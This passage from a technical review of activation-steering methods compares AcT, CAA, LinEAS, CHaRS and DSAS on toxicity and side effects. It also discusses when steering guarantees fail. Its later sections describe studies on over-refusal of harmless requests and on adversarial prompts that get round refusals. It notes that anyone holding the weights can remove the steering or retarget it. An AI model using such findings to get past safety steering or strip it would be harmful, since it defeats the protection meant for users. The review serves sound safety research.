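Mean-AcT also adds a difference of means at many layers, but the model still works. CAA probably does more damage because its additions accumulate in the residual stream, so the same difference is counted repeatedly. If toxic and non-toxic text differ by d in the stream at ten successive layers, adding d at each layer shifts the stream by 10d instead of d. Mean-AcT avoids this because it remeasures the difference at each layer after steering the earlier ones, and because in the AcT experiments it acted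 on the outputs of individual components before they join the stream. More data reduced the damage from CAA, but with 1,024 sentences per side, MMLU on Gemma was still 6.6 points below the unsteered model.

The LinEAS experiments also count against the claim that AcT is robust to the choice of model. In the original toxicity test, Linear-AcT worked best on Gemma when applied after the normalization layers, but at that location it raised DeepSeek-7B's toxicity from 4.30% to 5.62%. ITI raised it to 7.23%, while LinEAS lowered it to 2.30%. LinEAS's joint training therefore seems to make the result depend less on where the maps act, but it takes 564 seconds, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT and 4 for ITI.

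The methods differ most when two maps are combined. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted maps on Gemma2-2B for five concepts, such as night, football and fishing, and applied them in pairs, one after the other. Single Linear-AcT maps produced their concept 82% of the time, compared with 73% for LinEAS. Two Linear-AcT maps together produced both concepts in only 1.3% of texts, compared with 19% for the best version of LinEAS. Asking for both concepts in the prompt gave 17%, only slightly less than the best version of LinEAS.

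Straight-line maps interfere with each other in a way that pure shifts do not. Applying one map and then another gives

T₂(T₁(a)) = ω₂ω₁a + ω₂β₁ + β₂

so the second map rescales the first one's shift, and the order matters. Two pure shifts simply add. But LinEAS maps have the same form, so the form alone can't explain why Linear-AcT's combinations fail. The layer-by-layer fit probably matters more, because each later map expects activations that only its own earlier maps have changed.

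### Clusters and the average push

Later methods replace the single straight line with more flexible maps. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, start from the idea that a concept such as toxicity takes several forms, which may occupy different regions of activation space. Their method, CHaRS, clusters the source and target activations and pairs the clusters using optimal transport. It then moves each new activation by an average of the shifts between paired clusters, weighted toward the clusters nearest to that activation.

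In tests by Abdullaev and colleagues, CHaRS left less toxicity than Linear-AcT on all three models. The largest gain was on Qwen2.5-7B, where 1.03% of continuations were toxic with CHaRS and 1.80% with Linear-AcT, a reduction of 43%. On Gemma2-2B, CHaRS scored 1.1 points lower on MMLU and had a Wikipedia perplexity 0.44 higher, although they write that it caused no loss of general ability relative to Linear-AcT. Linear-AcT also reduced toxicity less in their runs than in the original ones, 4.4-fold instead of 7.5-fold on Gemma and 2.5-fold instead of 4.3-fold on Llama. They did not test Mean-AcT, so their results cannot show whether CHaRS improves on a plain difference of means.

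Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, made that comparison and proved why the two methods can be hard to tell apart. Let pᵢ be the share of source activations in cluster i, μᵢ the average of that cluster, and tᵢ the average point to which the transport plan sends it. The cluster's shift is then tᵢ − μᵢ, and whatever the plan,

Σ pᵢ(tᵢ − μᵢ) = m_b − m_a

The proof has two steps. First, the source cluster means, weighted by cluster size, sum to the mean of the whole source set: Σ pᵢμᵢ = m_a. Second, a transport plan must assign each target cluster exactly its share of the target activations, so the destinations, weighted by the same pᵢ, sum to the target mean: Σ pᵢtᵢ = m_b.

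For example, suppose three quarters of the source activations lie around 0 and one quarter around 4, while three quarters of the target activations lie around 5 and one quarter around 7. The means, 1 and 5.5, differ by 4.5. A plan that pairs the clusters in order shifts them by 5 and 3. A plan that sends both clusters to the overall target mean shifts them by 5.5 and 1.5. Weighted by cluster size, the shifts average 4.5 under both plans.

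CHaRS can therefore differ from a steering vector only when its cluster weights differ from the cluster sizes. With the default settings the two are nearly the same, so almost every activation receives roughly the difference of means. Makarov ran CHaRS with its authors' code and compared it with Mean-AcT on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, at two strengths on each model. The equivalence tests required toxicity to agree within 10% and perplexity within 2%. All eight tests found the methods equivalent within these margins.

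This result is hard to reconcile with a 43% improvement over Linear-AcT. If CHaRS behaves like Mean-AcT, the improvement would mean that Mean-AcT also beats Linear-AcT by a wide margin on Qwen2.5-7B, although the two performed similarly in the AcT paper's toxicity tests. Makarov did not test Qwen and used different decoding and toxicity classifiers, so the discrepancy remains unresolved.

Makarov then used the identity to build a map that can depart from the difference of means. It fits 32 clusters to individual tokens instead of text averages, pairs them sharply, and sends each token mainly to its nearest clusters. Applied to one layer at strength 3, this selective map left 37–39% less toxicity than the difference-of-means steering vector on Gemma and 51–61% less on Granite. The vector itself removed 76–85% of the toxicity. At equal strength, the map had somewhat higher perplexity, but when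 Makarov increased the vector's strength until it removed as much toxicity as the map, the vector's text was slightly less fluent. The map kept its advantage when the models' weights were compressed to eight and four bits.

The gain also appeared with two more toxicity classifiers on Granite, but with only one of them on Gemma. Gains of this size can therefore depend on the choice of classifier, and nearly all these toxicity comparisons use only one or two. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from treating tokens differently. A map built from the same clusters, but which pushes every token in almost the same way, left 14–30% less toxicity than the difference of means, so part of the gain may come from a better single direction.

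The difference of means has nevertheless performed well as a baseline. Makarov cites two broader benchmarks from 2025, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Im and Li, as evidence of its strength. In the toxicity tests of AcT, where it was fitted layer by layer, none of the more complex maps clearly outperformed it. The toxicity results all come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and it is unknown how the ranking changes with size.

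## What steering can and cannot guarantee for safety

A low toxicity rate is an average over the prompts in a test set, but a guarantee would also have to cover prompts that nobody has tried. AcT's notion of full transport suggests an argument for such a guarantee. If steered activations have the same distribution as activations on safe text, perhaps the output must be safe too. Part of this argument is correct, although Rodríguez and colleagues do not make it.

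### From matched activations to safe outputs

Everything after the steered layer is a fixed function of the activations it receives. If the steered activations had exactly the target distribution, the model would produce unsafe output exactly as often as it does on target examples. An approximate match gives an approximate version of this result:

|P(unsafe, steered) − P(unsafe, target)| ≤ D

Here D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. The guarantee holds only on average over source inputs, and it cannot ensure a rate of unsafe output below the target's own. If 1% of prompts always produce unsafe text, the average looks good, but an attacker who finds one of those prompts succeeds every time.

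D also compares the joint distribution of all the activations that later computation uses, across every token position. AcT matches the distribution of each activation separately, which can leave D at its maximum. Suppose two activations each equal 1 or −1 equally often, with the same sign on unsafe text and opposite signs on safe text. Each activation has the same distribution on both kinds of text, so Linear-AcT changes nothing and the output is as unsafe as before.

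The averages in this example are also equal, so no linear classifier can tell the two sets apart. But the product of the two numbers separates them perfectly, and the later layers of a network are nonlinear. Real activations are unlikely to be this extreme, but a few hundred sentences are far too few to estimate D over thousands of activations, so in practice nobody can calculate the bound.

The match is also between sentence averages, while the model generates text token by token. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) compared the two levels on Gemma 2 2B, using classifiers to pick out clearly toxic and clearly non-toxic tokens. The averages of these tokens were 2.84 times as far apart as the averages of the toxic and non-toxic sentence sets. By that measure, a mean shift at λ = 1 moves a toxic token only about 35% of the way to the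 non-toxic average. The ratio is probably too high, because picking only clear cases widens the gap, but it suggests that a shift large enough to match the sentence averages is too small for toxic tokens.

New prompts may produce activations unlike any in the data used to fit a steering method. Dalili and colleagues report that several strong steering methods raised scores on TruthfulQA but substantially lowered them on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their method therefore estimates how close each prompt is to the fitting examples and weakens or switches off steering when the prompt is too far from them. This protects the model's general ability, but an unfamiliar harmful prompt may receive no steering at all.

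Keeping λ at or below 1 does not close these gaps. AcT moves an activation by λ|T(a) − a|, so capping λ limits the size of the edit, but later layers can still amplify or cancel the edit. At λ = 1, Linear-AcT still left about 1 in 180 of Gemma's continuations toxic in one test and lowered Llama's MMLU score by 4.4 points in another.

### How often steering has the opposite effect

Researchers have stress-tested fixed steering vectors much more than AcT. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built CAA vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets and applied them to two chat models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the behaviour at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the results. A negative slope means the vector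 pushes the model the wrong way on that question. On several datasets this happened for almost half the questions, even though earlier papers had reported good average effects for such vectors.

The answer format caused part of the problem. A vector that only favoured the letter A would help on questions where A is the target answer and hurt on the others. Tan and colleagues randomised the letters to prevent this, but the models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter varied by dataset.

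They also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Most vectors still worked, but less well on average, and they transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for safety, where steering is often meant to produce behaviour the model does not already show.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated why steering vectors can be unreliable, using CAA on 36 datasets and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Steering lowered the model's preference for the target answer on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. This figure includes even small drops, so the share of answers that actually changed for the worse is presumably lower.

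Steering worked better when the differences between paired training activations pointed in similar directions, and when the activations with and without the behaviour separated cleanly along the steering vector. A developer can check both properties in the training data before steering. Seven formats for the training prompts gave vectors that performed about equally well, although some pairs of vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only 0.07. It is therefore hard to regard any one of them as the model's own direction for the behaviour.

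Braun (2026) concludes in a longer treatment, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that a constant shift is too simple for behaviours the model represents non-linearly. Linear-AcT adds a slope, which makes it only slightly more flexible than a constant shift. Braun and colleagues were unsure whether their results would carry over to more expressive methods, such as the full-matrix map of Singh and colleagues.

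*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests a different predictor. Billa takes the activations at earlier layers, applies the output layer that normally turns the final activations into word predictions, and counts how often the correct word already ranks first. Across 24 two-way concepts, the correlation between a concept's best score and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. The continents concept scored about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the target word by 0.77 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Concepts about odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering them typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

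The method also separates two kinds of failure. Sometimes a small trained network could recover a concept from a layer when the output layer could not. Difference-of-means steering failed in these cases, but Billa suggests that non-linear methods might succeed. Where even the trained network finds nothing, Billa concludes that no steering method can work, but the failure of one detector is not enough to support that conclusion. Across five less uniform groups of tasks, the predictor's correlation was only 0.18, and every test concerned a single next word, whereas safety usually depends on whole answers.

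A steering vector's effect may be reliable and still not come from the concept the vector is named after. To check for this, *SteerCheck* (2026) compares labelled directions with controls built the same way but with randomised signs. The ITI experiments used a simpler control, a push in a random direction.

Tan, Braun and Billa all tested difference-of-means vectors, so their failure rates do not apply directly to AcT. The closest evidence for AcT comes from the early LinEAS experiments, where Linear-AcT reduced Gemma's toxicity by 60% on standard prompts but only 42% on prompts written to provoke toxic output.

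### Effects on other safety behaviour

A steering vector can also have its intended effect and damage something else. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five steering methods on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They wanted the models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering mostly succeeded by the usual checks. The models generally answered more of the harmless requests, kept most of their fluency and general ability, and still refused most plainly harmful requests.

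Safety fell, however, on adversarial prompts, which people write to get around refusals. It dropped in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 5 to 30 points on a 100-point scale. Steering the largest Llama model with the difference of means lowered the safety score from 97 to 93 for plainly harmful requests, but from 55 to 27 for adversarial ones. The scores fell even though Goyal and Daumé III had included examples of correct refusals in the fitting data.

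In one study, activations on disguised harmful requests lay close to those on harmless requests, so steering that made the model more willing to answer one group also affected the other. This is also a problem for the argument from matched distributions, because an input can resemble the harmless examples at the steered layer and still be harmful.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured side effects more widely, across five methods, three models and 18 datasets. Steering against social bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, but it changed how often two of the models hallucinated. Steering against hallucination changed the models' political answers, from a 28% shift to the left to a 25% shift to the right, depending on the model.

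Reasoning scores, by contrast, changed by less than 2% on average, so general-ability tests such as MMLU may miss the side effects that matter most for safety.

Neither study included AcT, but there is no obvious reason it should be immune. Its maps reflect every difference between the source and target sentences. If the toxic examples mention politics more often than the non-toxic ones, the map will also move activations away from politics. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that the maps depend entirely on the samples used to fit them.

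### Steering only the inputs that need it

Most steering methods treat every input as if it came from the source distribution. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues show the problem this causes by steering a model away from bananas and towards refusals. When they gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man with two sons, CAA and ITI made it continue with text about programming.

Their remedy, Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), adjusts the strength for each token at each layer:

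t ← (1 − h(t))·t + h(t)·T(t)

Here t is the token's activation vector, T is any steering method, and h(t) is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely the token is to need steering. The classifier learns from the average activation of each sentence, using 32 source sentences and 32 neutral ones. If h(t) is 0.1, the activation moves a tenth of the way from t to T(t).

The toxicity tests used prompts designed to provoke toxic answers. For each method, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose the strength that gave the least toxicity without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%. They tested LinEAS but not Linear-AcT.

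| Method | Gemma 2 2B: toxic (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B: toxic (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 18.53 | 14.81 | 53.08 | 29.39 | 10.66 | 74.19 |
| CAA | 4.51 | 15.52 | 51.79 | 14.19 | 11.12 | 73.05 |
| CAA with DSAS | 3.48 | 14.78 | 51.78 | 9.79 | 11.02 | 73.02 |
| ITI | 6.97 | 14.98 | 52.19 | 18.76 | 11.00 | 72.72 |
| ITI with DSAS | 3.17 | 14.90 | 51.51 | 13.84 | 11.09 | 72.74 |
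| LinEAS | 6.50 | 14.78 | 51.99 | 15.57 | 11.04 | 73.59 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 2.26 | 15.48 | 51.60 | 12.80 | 11.09 | 73.81 |

DSAS lowered toxicity for every method on both models, and on a smaller Qwen model. Because it spares harmless tokens, a developer can steer the others harder for about the same overall damage. The choice of steering method mattered less than adding DSAS. Without DSAS, CAA even beat LinEAS on both models in the table, probably because CAA acted here on the attention outputs instead of the residual stream. But on the larger Qwen model, the best combination in the table left almost a tenth of the answers toxic.

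DSAS also makes safety depend on the classifier, since a harmful input it misses gets little or no steering. It might miss requests like the disguised ones in the experiments by Goyal and Daumé III. Siu and colleagues tested a different form of conditional steering and found that it usually reduced side effects without eliminating them. For bias, this method often intervened when it should not have, because the test questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to calibrate it.

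### Research probe or safeguard

Steering can be useful in research even if it fails on many inputs. If changing activations along a direction changes a model's behaviour, and suitable controls do not, researchers have evidence that the direction helps cause that behaviour. Tan and colleagues mention red-teaming, the deliberate search for a model's failures, as another use.

The best-known demonstration of steering is Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude of 2024, in which researchers amplified a learned feature for the bridge. Goyal and Daumé III cite a later study, by Durmus and co-authors, in which steering with such features to reduce social bias could also degrade the model's abilities. Apple's work on AcT and DSAS is also research, tested on openly available models. A safeguard in a product is harder to build because it must work on inputs that nobody selected, including some that people write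 to defeat it.

Steering still has practical advantages as a safeguard. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, CAA slowed generation by about 2%, and DSAS slowed it by another 2% to 6%. If developers find a side effect, they can weaken the steering or turn it off immediately.

They can also run the same prompts with and without steering and measure the difference. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, and only for prompts of that kind.

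These advantages make steering a reasonable safeguard to use alongside others, such as filters on the finished text and monitors like RepE's reading vectors. If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful cases and their failures are independent, 1% get past both. But two safeguards that rely on activations may well fail on the same disguised prompt, so a filter that checks the text probably adds more protection than a second activation monitor.

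Steering is easy to change, which is also a weakness because anyone with the model's weights can remove it or fit a map towards a different target. Rodríguez and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that AcT could lead to tools for censorship or misinformation, because in principle it can induce or suppress any concept. They add that AcT does not justify neglecting clean data and other alignment work during pre-training, which shape the weights and so remain in place when someone removes the steering.
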